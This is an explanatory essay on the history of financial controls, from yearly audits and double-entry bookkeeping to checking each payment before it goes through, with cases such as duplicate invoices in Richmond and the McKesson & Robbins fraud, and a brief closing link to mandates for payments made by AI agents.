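# From After-the-Fact Audit to Validation at the Moment of Transaction

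## What is the difference between auditing a transaction and validating it?

An audit is an independent review of records after the event. Companies usually have one a year, and the auditor usually looks at a sample of the entries because checking them all would take too long. In validation, a person or a program tests one transaction against rules or data before accepting it, and can refuse it. Both exist to deal with error (a bill paid twice) and fraud (a bill for goods that nobody delivered). For most of the history of bookkeeping, businesses relied mainly on the later review because a clerk's time was too expensive to spend on testing every entry as it came in. Computers made testing cheaper, and can now compare each new entry with millions of old ones before the new entry takes effect.

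How far has control over money moved to the moment of transaction? Should it move there for payments made by AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions without a person approving each step?

### One invoice, entered twice

A supplier bills a company $10,000, and a clerk enters the invoice on Monday. On Thursday the supplier sends a reminder with the same invoice attached, and a colleague enters it again. The company is now set to pay $20,000 for $10,000 worth of goods.

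Suppose the company's only safeguard is its yearly audit. Both payments go out, and some months later an auditor checks a sample of payments that may not include the duplicate. Fraud cases give some idea of the delay. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone found it, compared with 18 months when an external audit found it and 7 months when automated transaction monitoring did. Those last two figures are based on only a few dozen cases each, and external auditors may end up with the better-hidden frauds. About nine in ten of the fraudsters also concealed what they did, whereas nobody hides an honest duplicate. So 18 months is a poor estimate for the invoice, though automated monitoring would probably still find it sooner than an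 external audit would.

Suppose the company instead has a program that compares each day's entries with earlier ones every night and lists the pairs that look alike. Someone reads the list on Friday morning. A clerk cancels the second payment if it is still queued, but if it has already been sent, the company has to ask for its money back after one day.

In a third arrangement, the program compares invoice numbers while the colleague is still typing, so the second payment is never created. Oracle's *Considerations for the Duplication of Invoice Legal Number* describes a setting like this, which produces an error when someone enters a number already on file.

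All three arrangements can use the same comparison. Documentation that Krise Systems hosts describes an invoice-entry program that can be set to accept a duplicate number silently, accept it after a warning, or return an error. A separate report lists suspected duplicate payments afterwards. Validation differs from review in when the test runs and whether it can stop the transaction.

Real organisations do pay invoices twice. Ali (2026), in *Continuous Monitoring*, found 50 duplicate payments worth $5.76 million among the roughly 237,000 invoices that the city of Richmond, Virginia, processed over two fiscal years. The city had already caught and recovered 23 of them, including a wire transfer of $5.09 million. Nobody had noticed the other 27 until the city auditor's office looked for them. Those averaged about $5,600, much nearer the size of the invoice in the example.

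### The life of a payment

A payment passes through several stages between the typing of an invoice and the point when it can no longer be undone, and a check can happen at almost any of them. The terms here mostly follow *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* from CPMI, the central banks' committee on payments.

| Stage | What happens | Checks that can sit here | What the payer can still undo |
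|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A clerk or program enters the invoice and prepares an order to pay it | Comparison with earlier invoices, the purchase order and the supplier list | Everything: the clerk deletes the draft |
| Authorisation | Someone with authority, or a system acting for them, decides that the payment may proceed | Spending limits; a second person's approval | Everything: the approver withdraws consent |
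| Posting | The company records the payment in its ledger | A test that the entry balances and that the accounts exist | The record, through a reversing entry; the order too, if it has not left |
| Clearing | Banks transmit and reconcile the order, and may net it against others | Format, available funds, details of the receiving account | The order, until the payer's bank accepts it; after that, only with the bank's agreement or under a system rule |
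| Settlement | A transfer discharges the payment | A last test of funds or limits before the transfer | Depends on the system; some allow a reversal for a few days |
| Finality | The transfer becomes irrevocable | Only a review after the event | Nothing, without the recipient's consent or a court |

Real systems do not always follow this order. A company may record the invoice as a debt weeks before paying it, and instant payment systems complete the last three stages within seconds, which still leaves time for a check. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Asked and answered* describes how FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, sends the receiving bank a request to validate the payment, with a time limit on the exchange. Older systems have a similar check. The ECB's *Glossary of terms related to payment, clearing and settlement systems* (2008) defines acceptance as the point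 at which a system takes in a transfer order for processing, possibly after checking technical standards or available funds.

A payment order becomes harder to cancel once a bank accepts it. Under New York's commercial code, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), a company can cancel an order if its message arrives in time for the bank to act before accepting the order. After acceptance, the company needs the bank's agreement unless a payment system rule allows cancellation without it. Once the supplier's bank has also accepted the order, it can be cancelled only if it was unauthorised or contained a listed kind of mistake, such as a duplicate payment, a wrong payee or too large an amount. The supplier's bank may then reclaim the money from the supplier as far as the law of mistake allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the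 company must also reimburse its own bank for any losses and legal fees caused by the attempt, even if it fails.

Nacha governs the ACH network, which handles batch payments between US bank accounts, including most payroll and direct debits. According to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a company may reverse a duplicate payment if the reversal reaches the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. The nightly report in the example comes well within that window, while the yearly audit comes months too late. But a reversal is a second transaction in the opposite direction, and it can fail. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns that the receiving bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it if the account is short of funds. A bank asked The Clearing House (2021), a payments company owned by large banks, about a customer who had sent duplicate credits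 and had a reversal returned for insufficient funds. The Clearing House answered that the customer could try again if the new attempt still met the five-day limit.

Richmond's recoveries show that it is much easier to stop a payment than to get the money back. Of the $151,730 in duplicate payments that had gone unnoticed, departments had recovered $10,142 by the time Ali reported. All but $462 came from three payments that had not yet cleared the bank, so finance staff could void them. Recovery from suppliers had only just begun, so the final figure may be higher.

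### Controls and their errors

Accountants sort checks by their timing. A preventive control can stop a transaction before it takes effect, while a detective control looks for bad transactions afterward. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) uses the same division and notes that many checks can serve as either, depending on when and how managers apply them. For example, a search for duplicates can run before or after a transaction takes effect.

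Detecting a bad payment does not by itself recover the money. Someone has to take corrective action, which may mean fixing the payment or the process that let it through. According to GAO, the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly that happens. Corrective controls can also fail. When Richmond's staff voided the three uncleared payments, the city's accounting system automatically reissued them the same day because it could not cancel invoices whose purchase orders were finally closed. Staff had to void the payments again and put a manual hold on the invoices.

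GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because, it says, they generally use resources most cost-efficiently. Where prevention would be better but isn't feasible, managers should strengthen and speed up detection. Preventive controls also produce errors, and whether prevention is cheaper depends on what those errors cost.

A check can block a good transaction, which is called a false refusal, or let a bad one through. The business software company SAP documents both errors in its own products. SAP's *Duplicate invoice error when re-uploading invoices after credit memo cancellation* describes a company that posts an invoice, cancels it, and uploads a corrected version with the same reference number but a different amount. The program refuses the corrected version as a duplicate because the cancelled invoice is still on file and the standard comparison covers the company, vendor,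 reference number, invoice date and currency, but not the amount. SAP recommends adding a suffix such as "-2" to the reference number.

This advice works, but it is slightly alarming because Ali lists small variations in invoice numbers among the common causes of duplicate payments. The workaround that gets a legitimate invoice past the check will also let a duplicate through. Adding the amount to the comparison would also let through a second copy with a mistyped amount.

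The check misses duplicates for more mundane reasons. SAP support staff explain that it cannot match two copies of an invoice if they are under different vendor records or in different currencies. They add that, in the standard configuration, invoices arriving through automatic processes are not checked for duplicates, and the customer has to install and switch on a fix. According to SAP's *Invoice Duplicate Check for Different Document Types*, the same invoice also passes if someone posts it under a different document type.

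A broader search catches more duplicate payments but also flags more good ones. Richmond's auditors searched for invoices with different numbers but the same vendor, date and amount, and for invoices with the same number and amount that one department had paid to different vendors. Comparing invoice numbers within each vendor's account would miss both patterns. The search flagged 5,249 invoices. The auditors followed up 204, confirmed 50 as duplicates, could not decide about 17, and did not judge the other 137 to be duplicates. Because they chose which invoices to follow up, these proportions are weak evidence about the remaining five thousand. If the same search had been used to block payments before they were made, it would have held up 137 apparently good payments within that group in order to stop 50 bad ones. Because it ran after payment, it delayed none of them, though it did create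 some paperwork for the departments.

### Valid and wanted

A check can test a transaction only against the data available to it, and most of the limits of validation follow from this. GAO counts a transaction as valid if it actually occurred, relates to the organisation, and followed the prescribed procedures, whether or not anyone was satisfied with it.

Suppose the $10,000 invoice arrives only once, with a new number, from an approved supplier and within budget, but it bills for 100 office chairs when the office wanted 10. If someone recorded the original order, a program can compare the quantities and refuse the invoice. If the order was made only by phone, the program has nothing to compare, so the invoice passes every check and is valid, even though it isn't what the owner of the money wanted. GAO therefore treats missing data as a risk in itself and asks managers whether a programme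 has the information to verify that a payment is accurate. In Richmond, about 26% of the duplicate payments had no purchase order to match the invoice against.

More data narrows the gap but probably can't close it, because people rarely write down everything they want, and some of what matters happens after the payment goes out. The chairs may arrive broken, for example. An auditor six months later can see the delivery note and the complaint, and can ask the department what it meant to buy. Richmond's auditors did much the same when they sent each department its list of suspicious invoices and asked for an explanation. Access to this information is the one real advantage late review has over validation, though by then there is much that nobody can undo.

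### From ledgers to agents

The main dates run as follows.

- **1299–1300:** A Florentine merchant firm in Provence keeps one of the oldest surviving ledgers in double entry, which records every amount twice, as a debit and as a credit.
- **1494:** Luca Pacioli publishes the first printed account of the method, in Venice.
- **1844:** Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act requires registered companies to appoint auditors.
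- **1866:** Britain makes a single official responsible both for approving the release of public money and for auditing its use afterwards.
- **1973:** The card network that later became Visa starts electronic authorisation of purchases.
- **1981:** The computer scientist Jim Gray sets out the database transaction, a group of changes that takes effect as a whole or not at all.
- **1991:** Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper describe continuous auditing, which they had developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories.
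- **2010:** US regulators require brokers to check orders against risk limits before the orders reach a stock exchange.
- **2023:** The Federal Reserve opens FedNow.
- **2025:** GAO revises its standards to put more weight on preventive controls. In the same year Google announces a protocol for payments by AI agents, built around mandates. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy or pay, within what limits and for whom.

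The British official of 1866 was already checking before payment, with pen and paper, while continuous auditing in 1991 still looked at records after the event, though with much less delay. These dates therefore don't show a steady move from late checks to early ones. The mandate does add a written record of the owner's wishes, which the invoice programs lacked, so the check can compare the payment with that record. Someone who wants 10 chairs can specify that number in the mandate. If they leave it out, an agent that buys 100 within the spending limit has made a valid payment.

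## What could ledgers and periodic audits catch before computers?

In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction in two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit of the same amount in the other. An account is a running record of one thing, such as cash, equipment or sales. "Debit" means little more than an entry on the left, and "credit" an entry on the right. If the clerk has made every entry properly, the accounts with debit balances add up to the same total as the accounts with credit balances. Bookkeepers call this comparison a trial balance. It takes little work because it needs only the ledger, but for the same reason it can't show whether the ledger matches reality.

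### Four transactions and one mistake

*Double Entry Bookkeeping and Error Correction* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 1996) uses the example of a company with four transactions. The company sells shares for $100, buys equipment for $80, makes cash sales of $30, and records $20 of depreciation, the value the equipment loses through use. Each transaction changes two of the company's six accounts. In the table, the first three accounts have debit balances and the last three have credit balances.

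| | Cash | Equipment | Depreciation expense | Accumulated depreciation | Capital stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells shares | +100 | | | | +100 | |
| Buys equipment | −80 | +80 | | | | |
| Makes cash sales | +30 | | | | | +30 |
| Records depreciation | | | +20 | +20 | | |
| Balance the transactions imply | 50 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Balance in the ledger | 50 | 92 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
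| Difference | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct balances total 150 on each side, but the clerk has written 92 for equipment instead of 80, so the debit side totals 162. The trial balance shows that something is wrong, but not where. Equipment or cash could be 12 too high, or sales could be 12 too low. The clerk may also have made several mistakes whose net effect is 12.

Someone has to go back to the transactions to find the mistake. Only one involved equipment, and it was for $80, so that account's balance should be $80. Doing the same for every account gives the bottom row of the table, which shows where the error is and how large it is.

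Let *t* be the list of transaction amounts (100, 80, 30, 20) and let *G* be the top four rows of the table with 1, −1 and 0 in place of the amounts. The correct balances are *a* = *tG*. If the company's stated figures are *t′* and *a′*, the differences are *s* = *a′* − *t′G*. In coding theory, the mathematics of errors in transmitted data, *s* is called the syndrome. One wrong balance produces one non-zero number in *s*, while one wrong transaction amount produces two, because every transaction involves two accounts. Arya and colleagues prove that *s* is enough to locate and correct any single error and to detect any two, provided that no two transactions use the same pair of accounts.

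Suppose the ledger shows cash of 40 and equipment of 90. Both sides still total 150, so the trial balance shows no error. The syndrome is −10 for cash and +10 for equipment. Either both balances are wrong, or the equipment cost $90 and the list of transactions is wrong. The bookkeeper can't determine which from the arithmetic alone, but knows to check the cash and equipment entries.

More accounts make errors easier to locate. In a larger example, Arya and colleagues describe a company that records cash sales, sales of shares and dividends in the same two accounts. A $200 error in the record of cash sales could then equally be an error in the record of share sales or dividends. Separate accounts for capital stock and dividends remove the ambiguity.

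Three errors can cancel out. If someone overstates a credit sale by $10, and the balances for sales and customers' debts are also $10 too high, all the figures still agree. An honest clerk is unlikely to do this by accident, except by copying a wrong amount through the books, but it is the obvious method for a fraudster.

Balancing can miss several problems with the $10,000 invoice from the earlier example. If the clerk forgets to enter it, both sides are $10,000 too low and still agree. If two clerks enter it, both sides are $10,000 too high. If a clerk records office chairs as repairs, the right amount is in the wrong account. An invoice for chairs that nobody delivered produces the same pair of entries as a real one. Going back to the list of transactions doesn't help much, because the list contains the same error or false entry.

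A clerk could also write an unbalanced entry in a paper ledger, and the discrepancy would be found only when someone next added up the accounts. Software would later reject unbalanced entries before recording them.

### How many merchants used it?

Double entry was in use in Italy by about 1300, but many merchants did without it for centuries. Yamey (2004), in *Pacioli's De Scripturis in the Context of the Spread of Double Entry*, knows of only one surviving sixteenth-century English example, a journal that the merchant Thomas Gresham began in 1546. Yamey can name eight English merchants who used double entry in the seventeenth century, along with the East India Company and the Bank of England, but several other prominent merchants kept their books differently. Even in Italy, a study of the surviving books of local merchants and tradesmen in late medieval Prato found none in double entry.

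Luca Pacioli's printed description of double-entry bookkeeping, published in 1494, probably taught few merchants directly. It takes up a small part of a book with more than 600 large pages and has no worked set of accounts. In Yamey's view, it also muddles several procedures in the chapter on balancing and closing the ledger, the part readers would most need for catching errors. Teachers and travelling apprentices seem to have done more to spread the method.

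Yamey also doubts that double entry mattered as much as some historians have claimed. G. D. Ramsay, for example, thought that English foreign trade under Elizabeth I would have suffered grievously without it, which is hard to believe if hardly any English merchants used it. The evidence is limited to the account books that survived and that scholars chose to study. Scholars probably favoured large and famous firms, so double entry may have been even rarer than these books suggest.

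Someone who kept good books could also still commit fraud. Jan della Faille learned double entry in Venice and ran his employer's branch in Antwerp. Yamey calls the entries in della Faille's journals perfect examples of the Venetian form. Yet della Faille defrauded his employer, whose heirs spent years in litigation with him.

### From every voucher to a sample

An auditor could look for some of what balancing misses. *Auditing*, by Maltby and Chandler, describes how auditors on medieval English estates questioned the local official aloud about his accounts. The auditors estimated how much corn the land should have yielded and charged him for any shortfall. This could catch an omission, because the estimate didn't come from the official's own records.

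Company audits in the nineteenth century focused more on the books. In 1849 a House of Lords committee on railway accounts wanted auditors to compare the entries with the vouchers (the invoices, receipts and other papers behind them) and to check that someone had properly authorised each payment. Auditors never quite agreed on how much to check. Lawrence Dicksee reported in his 1892 textbook that some merely compared the balance sheet with the books, while others thought they had to trace every transaction to its source.

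In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the English Court of Appeal considered how suspicious an auditor must be. The mill's manager had exaggerated its stock for years, and the auditors had relied on his certificates instead of checking the quantities. The court held that the auditors were not liable, because auditors with no grounds for suspicion could trust the company's responsible officials. One judge described the auditor as a watchdog, not a bloodhound. Maltby and Chandler cite the historian Christopher Napier's view that judges were reluctant to hold auditors to a stricter duty than that of non-executive directors.

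According to Matthews (2006), who drew on interviews, questionnaires, textbooks and trade journals, the typical British audit remained a check of the bookkeeping until the 1960s. Auditors went through the vouchers, compared the ledger with the books of first entry, and added up the columns again. Arya and colleagues put roughly this test, without the vouchers, into algebra. The auditors also did a fair amount of their clients' accounting, so some of them must have been checking their own work.

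After that, auditors relied more on samples and on their clients' own controls. Matthews attributes the change to larger clients with more professional accounting staff. If an auditor finds that one clerk orders goods, another receives them and a third pays for them, the auditor may reasonably examine fewer payments, because each clerk is likely to notice some of the others' mistakes.

The date of the change is a little uncertain. Maltby and Chandler report Michael Power's argument that auditors had been testing selected entries for about thirty years before textbooks took up sampling in the 1930s. In his view, the textbooks gave scientific authority to something auditors were already doing to save money. Both views could be right if sampling began with the largest clients and took decades to become typical. Brown and Salquist (1972), in *Some Historical Auditing Milestones*, say that companies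 in the United States grew too large for detailed checking, which left sampling as the only realistic method.

Sampling can show whether a ledger is roughly right, but it is poor at finding rare errors. A random sample of 500 of Richmond's 237,000 or so invoices would have had about a 10% chance of including any of the 50 confirmed duplicates, and a 50% chance would have required a sample of about 3,300. Even then, the auditor might not have recognised the duplicate, because one copy of an invoice looks normal if the other isn't in the sample. With full vouching, the same auditor would at least have seen both copies, though perhaps weeks apart.

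### McKesson & Robbins

At McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company whose accounting fraud came to light in December 1938, every false entry had supporting documents. Checking a larger sample of entries, or even vouching all of them, would therefore have helped little.

McKesson's president, who called himself Dr F. Donald Coster, was in fact Philip Musica, a convicted swindler, according to *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference* (Foster and Strauch, 2009). In an earlier fraud, Musica had borrowed from banks against crates of supposedly expensive human hair. The invoices valued the hair at $370,000, but investigators found that the crates held barbershop sweepings worth $250. Three of his brothers helped him at McKesson under assumed names. One was assistant treasurer, another was in charge of stock, and the third, Arthur, worked outside the company.

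On paper, McKesson bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who stored them until an agent called W. W. Smith & Co. sold them abroad. The customers paid a private Canadian bank, Manning & Company, which used the money to pay the suppliers for more drugs. But the suppliers, the agent and the bank were all dummy firms, and no drugs changed hands. Arthur wrote their letters in Brooklyn, using a separate typewriter for each firm. He sent most of the papers to Montreal, where a typist put them in new envelopes and posted them to McKesson.

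The false transactions balanced. A sale increased both sales and customers' debts, a payment turned the debts into money at Manning, and a purchase turned that money into inventory. McKesson's ordinary accounting staff entered all this alongside the company's real business. The profits accumulated as inventory and debts, never as money the company could spend. After the stock market crash of 1929, Musica also took $634,000 of McKesson's real cash, supposedly to buy drugs, and used it to cover margin calls on his own share accounts.

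In March 1939 the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, sent its members a summary of the evidence. The balance sheet for the end of 1937 had shown $44.3 million of inventory and $25.8 million owed by customers. About $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the customer debts did not exist. Henselmann and Hofmann, in *Case 1*, put the fictitious items at more than 20% of the company's stated assets.

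The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. According to their testimony, as the American Institute of Accountants summarised it, they compared the stock lists with the stock records and checked prices against invoices and trade journals. Company officials certified the quantities, much as the manager had at Kingston. The auditors also received forged letters that appeared to come directly from the five suppliers, confirming how much stock each was holding. For the customers' debts, they tested charges against invoices and shipping papers, which were also forged, and saw that large payments had come in after the end of the year.

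The auditors did not visit the Canadian warehouses or write to the customers. The president had asked them not to write. They also thought it unnecessary because the accounts looked excellent and W. W. Smith had guaranteed up to $900,000 of any losses, though the guarantee turned out to be worthless.

The discovery of the fraud began in 1937, when the treasurer, Julian Thompson, wondered why the most profitable part of the business never sent back any cash. The directors voted to reduce the stock of crude drugs by $1 million, but a year later it had grown. Thompson then found that the stock was uninsured. The auditors' files held credit reports on W. W. Smith that appeared to come from the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Thompson took copies to the agency, which identified them as forgeries. In December 1938 he told Musica that the evidence was going to the company's executive committee. Trading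 in the shares stopped on 6 December, and Musica killed himself ten days later as federal officers arrived to arrest him.

The company's controller testified that the fraud would have been impossible without collusion between the president, the assistant treasurer, the head of stock and someone outside. Collusion defeats separation of duties, the practice of dividing a transaction among people so that nobody can complete and conceal it alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, still concluded that alert auditors should have noticed the inflated figures even with the procedures they were using. Foster and Strauch mention, for example, records of goods travelling from South America to Australia "by truck".

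The Institute published new guidance, *Extensions of Auditing Procedure*, in May 1939. Foster and Strauch explain that the case added two procedures to the normal audit. Auditors had to watch companies count their stock, if the stock was significant and watching was practicable, and confirm debts directly with customers. The company still does the counting, and auditors can skip confirmation in some cases, such as when the debts are too small to matter.

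Watching the inventory count would probably have exposed McKesson, because the Canadian warehouses were mail drops. Confirmation is easier to defeat, because people who could forge letters from suppliers could presumably have forged replies from customers. It might still have worked here, since some of the supposed trading partners were well-known firms that had no record of any dealings. Both procedures use evidence from outside the company's books, which the earlier checks lacked.

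The SEC also amended its own rules in February 1941 (*Accounting Series Releases*, 1968). Auditors now had to disclose and explain any normal procedure they had left out for a significant item, and to consider the adequacy of the company's internal controls when deciding how much to examine. American regulators had therefore written reliance on the client's controls into the rules about twenty years before Matthews finds it becoming typical in Britain, and just after a case in which the people running the company had defeated those controls.

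### How frauds come to light now

People inside organisations still discover far more frauds than outside auditors do. In ACFE's 2026 report, tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit uncovered 15%, management review 13%, and external audit at most 3%. In the Asia-Pacific cases, the share uncovered by external audits of financial statements rounds to zero, although 85% of the victims had such audits.

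The typical duration of 12 months is down from 18 in the 2016 edition, but it has not improved since 2022. False billing typically took 14 months to find. A third of all frauds were found within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that ran for more than five years had a median loss of $1.115 million. More than half of the victims (56%) got nothing back.

These cases are not a random sample of fraud. ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and kept only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. Small frauds are probably underrepresented, and undiscovered frauds are missing altogether, including any that have run for decades. About 22% of respondents were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors, so the survey may understate how often external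 audits find fraud. It also can't count frauds that people decided not to attempt because they expected an audit.

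## Were payments ever checked in advance before computers?

For centuries before computers, tax collectors, shopkeepers and governments had ways to control a payment before or while the money changed hands. Controls that took little work tested only one simple thing, such as whether a second official had signed. Thorough controls needed so many clerks that the United States government, for example, largely moved its central auditors to other work.

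### Sticks, signatures and cash boxes

From the twelfth century, England's Exchequer, the office that collected the king's revenue, gave notched sticks called tallies as receipts. *The Dialogue concerning the Exchequer*, a treatise that several scholars date to 1178–79, explains how to cut them. A notch for £1,000 was as wide as the palm of a hand, and one for £1 was as wide as a grain of ripe barley. A penny was marked with a cut that removed no wood. An official then split the stick through the notches. According to *Exchequer Tallies* (Jenkinson, 1911), the payer took the larger piece and the Exchequer kept the smaller one.

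Anyone who wanted to change the amount on a tally would have had to cut both pieces, and another person held the second one. In 1297 a sheriff gave William de Brochose 60 shillings to take to the Exchequer, along with a tally for 5 marks (about 67 shillings) that the sheriff had already paid in. De Brochose kept the cash and cut another 60 shillings into the tally. The Exchequer's piece would still have shown 5 marks. Jenkinson thinks this kind of fraud was hopeless as long as the Exchequer did its duty.

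That duty came later, however. Sheriffs paid in money at Easter on accounts that the Exchequer didn't audit until Michaelmas, at the end of September. The tally made a fixed record of the amount when the money was paid, which made the audit more reliable, but it couldn't stop a bad payment.

By the 1320s the Exchequer was also regularly using tallies to pay its debts, and in these payments the stick did work as a check in advance. Suppose a customs collector owed the king £7, and the king owed a lord £7. The Exchequer made out a tally as a receipt to the collector but gave it to the lord, who handed it over only in exchange for the money. The collector had good reason to insist on the tally, since it proved he had paid. But a genuine tally didn't guarantee that the collector had any money. In 1444 the Exchequer issued £7 from the Chichester customs for Lord Bourchier, who had returned an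 earlier tally, apparently because he had trouble collecting on it.

A countersignature is a simpler check, in which one official draws up an order to pay and a second official must also sign it. When Congress created the US Treasury in 1789, it had a Comptroller countersign the warrants (orders to release money) that the Secretary of the Treasury drew, as Trask (1991) explains in *GAO History 1921-1991*. This separation of duties fails if the two people collude, as the managers of McKesson & Robbins did, or if the second one signs without reading.

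A petty-cash float instead limits how much money is at risk. For example, a company gives a clerk $100 for small purchases. The clerk puts a receipt in the cash box for every dollar spent, so the cash and receipts should always add up to $100. When the cash runs low, a cashier checks the receipts and replaces exactly the amount they cover. Any improper purchase the cashier finds has already been paid for, but the company's exposure, the most it can lose before someone notices a fault and stops it, is $100.

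Accountants call this an imprest system, and governments also used "imprest" for money they advanced to officials. Under the UK's *Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866*, a department couldn't count an advance as spent until it had received and approved an account of where the money went.

### The cash register

James Ritty ran a café and bar in Dayton, Ohio. He kept the takings in an open drawer, and his bartenders stole from it. According to a history titled *James Ritty*, he got the idea for the cash register on a voyage to Europe, when he saw a device that counted the turns of the ship's propeller shaft. Other merchants had the same problem because, as Kidwell explains in *Mathematical Treasure*, they were increasingly hiring strangers to work in their stores.

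James and his brother John patented a machine in 1879 under the title *Improvement in Cash Register and Indicator*. The clerk pressed a key for the amount of the sale, and a hand on a dial pointed to that amount while wheels inside added it to a running total. A bell rang only if the clerk had pressed the key all the way down, so a customer who heard no bell knew the clerk hadn't recorded the payment properly. Only the owner could open the case that held the total, and nobody could reset the machine without opening it.

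The customer therefore checked the single sale, and the owner checked the day's total. Neither could do the other's check, because the customer didn't know what other customers had paid and the owner, who might be out all day, didn't know what any one customer had bought.

In *Cash Register and Indicator*, Ritty and Birch (1883) replaced the dial with small numbered tablets that popped up behind glass. Each tablet stayed up until the clerk pressed a different key, and the machine couldn't raise one without counting its value. Each key had its own counter. In the patent's example, the counters for the five-, ten- and fifteen-cent keys show $12.50, $20.40 and $18.45 at the end of the day. If the clerk had used no other keys, the till should hold $51.35 in takings. If it held $49.35, the owner would know that $2 was missing, but not which of the 577 sales it came from.

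The machine couldn't block a sale, and the early models had no cash drawer, so a clerk could still take a customer's money without touching a key. The check worked only if the customer was paying attention, and customers in a bar may not have been. It also couldn't stop a clerk from charging a friend half price if the friend said nothing.

The Rittys never sold the dial models. The first version to reach the market pricked a hole in a roll of paper for each sale, and the owner counted the holes at the end of the day. After struggling for nearly two years to build up the business, the brothers sold it and its patents for $1,000.

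### Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General

The 1866 Act made a single official, the Comptroller and Auditor General, responsible for both an early check and a late one. As Comptroller, this official controlled the release of public money. The government kept its money at the Bank of England and the Bank of Ireland, and the Treasury could draw on it only after the Comptroller had granted a credit, which could not exceed what Parliament had approved. The banks then sent the Comptroller a daily account of every transfer.

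As Auditor General, the same official examined each department's yearly accounts. The Act required the official to check whether vouchers or other proofs supported the payments and whether the department had spent the money on what Parliament intended. The results went to the House of Commons.

The advance check covered only totals. If Parliament had voted £100,000 for a service, the Comptroller could refuse to release more than that. But the Comptroller had no say when a department paid a builder £500 out of the £100,000, and couldn't stop it from paying the same builder twice. If the audit later found a payment like that and the department couldn't justify it, the Treasury decided how to enter it in the accounts.

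The audit could also be slow. For interest on the national debt and similar charges, the report was due in Parliament by 31 January, ten months after the end of the financial year. A payment made in early April could be almost 22 months old by then. Parliament seems to have seen the problem, because it gave the auditor free access to departments' books so that the examination could keep pace with the payments as far as possible.

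According to the National Audit Office's *The early years*, the auditor at first had to examine every transaction, which became increasingly unrealistic as government grew, particularly during the First World War. An Act of 1921 allowed sampling and some reliance on departments' own controls. However, the 1866 Act had already allowed some exceptions to full examination. For some services, the auditor could accept vouchers once satisfied that the department had fully checked and certified them. For the rest, the auditor had to test the arithmetic but could skip re-examining certified items if the Treasury agreed.

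### The United States tries checking first

American practice changed more than once. John McCarl, who became the first Comptroller General in 1921, noted that the federal government had originally paid its bills only by Treasury warrant, and only after an audit. As the number of payments grew, the Treasury turned to disbursing agents, officials who paid bills before they were audited. By the 1920s, about 1,000 of these agents worked for the agencies whose bills they paid.

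The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 moved auditing out of the Treasury and into the new General Accounting Office (GAO), which McCarl headed. GAO was independent of the departments it audited. In March 1927 its Audit Division began checking vouchers before payment, a practice called pre-audit. McCarl argued that recovering improper payments afterwards was slow and expensive, caused the recipients hardship, and sometimes failed.

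Trask reports that the division pre-audited 721,561 vouchers in 1930 and found 97% of them correct, leaving more than 21,000 that were not. Some of these may have been for reasonable expenses, because McCarl applied the law to the letter. He reportedly rejected a $1.50 bill for lunch in Alexandria, Virginia, saying that no lunch in that part of the state was worth that much.

Pre-audit also needed a lot of staff. In 1934 GAO opened its first field office, in Lexington, Kentucky, just to check payments to tobacco farmers before the government made them. The next year it sent staff to ten places in the South to do the same for cotton. GAO grew from about 1,950 staff in 1933 to over 4,400 in 1936, partly because of such programmes.

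Departments resented the control. In 1922 the Secretary of War objected to a rule that transport bills must go to GAO for clearance before payment. The Attorney General declared that Comptroller General McCarl had no power to make the rule. McCarl replied that the Attorney General couldn't overrule him, and agencies split over which man to follow.

A committee that President Roosevelt appointed in 1936 objected on principle that the Comptroller General was "auditing his own accounting". GAO settled claims, prescribed how agencies kept their accounts and made final decisions on how they could use their funds, and it also audited the results. The committee wanted GAO to give up its control over accounting systems and to station auditors near the agencies to check payments independently, at almost the same time as the agencies made them. This would also have reduced the delay of doing everything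 in Washington. Congress didn't pass the bills that followed.

During the war, vouchers came in faster than GAO could audit them. It received 26 million in 1943 and 61 million in 1944, and an estimated 35 million were still waiting to be audited when the war ended. Its staff peaked at 14,904 in 1946. To clear the backlog of freight bills, most of them from railways, GAO ran an accelerated audit of payments that agencies had already made. Examiners who later lost their jobs told Congress that GAO had stamped many of these vouchers as audited without really examining them. GAO had to do the work again and found millions of dollars in overcharges.

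GAO never relied only on checking payments in advance, as the wartime freight audit shows, but it did retreat from central checking. The Budget and Accounting Procedures Act of 1950 made the executive branch responsible for its own accounting systems and required the Comptroller General to consider the quality of each agency's controls when deciding how many vouchers to examine. GAO handed voucher checking over to the agencies and reviewed their financial controls and management instead.

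Some checks before payment therefore survived inside the government departments that were spending the money, although outside auditors largely stopped checking payments in advance. Since 1933, for instance, the Treasury's disbursing division had been allowed to pay a bill only after an authorised official had certified it.

### Why auditors stopped approving payments

*The Lima Declaration* (1977), issued by INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, defines pre-audit as a review of administrative or financial activities before the fact, and post-audit as a review after the fact. Pre-audit can prevent damage, but it creates too much work when the national audit office does it, and it blurs responsibility. Post-audit makes clear who is accountable, and may lead to compensation and stop the same problem from happening again. INTOSAI considers effective pre-audit indispensable,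 but accepts that either the national audit office or another body can carry it out. Every national audit office must do post-audit.

If an auditor approves a bridge contract before an official signs it, and a year later the bridge turns out to have cost twice what it should, the official can say that the auditor approved it. The auditor, who now has to report on the contract, has a reason to be lenient. If the auditor had stayed out of the decision, only the official would be responsible for explaining the cost.

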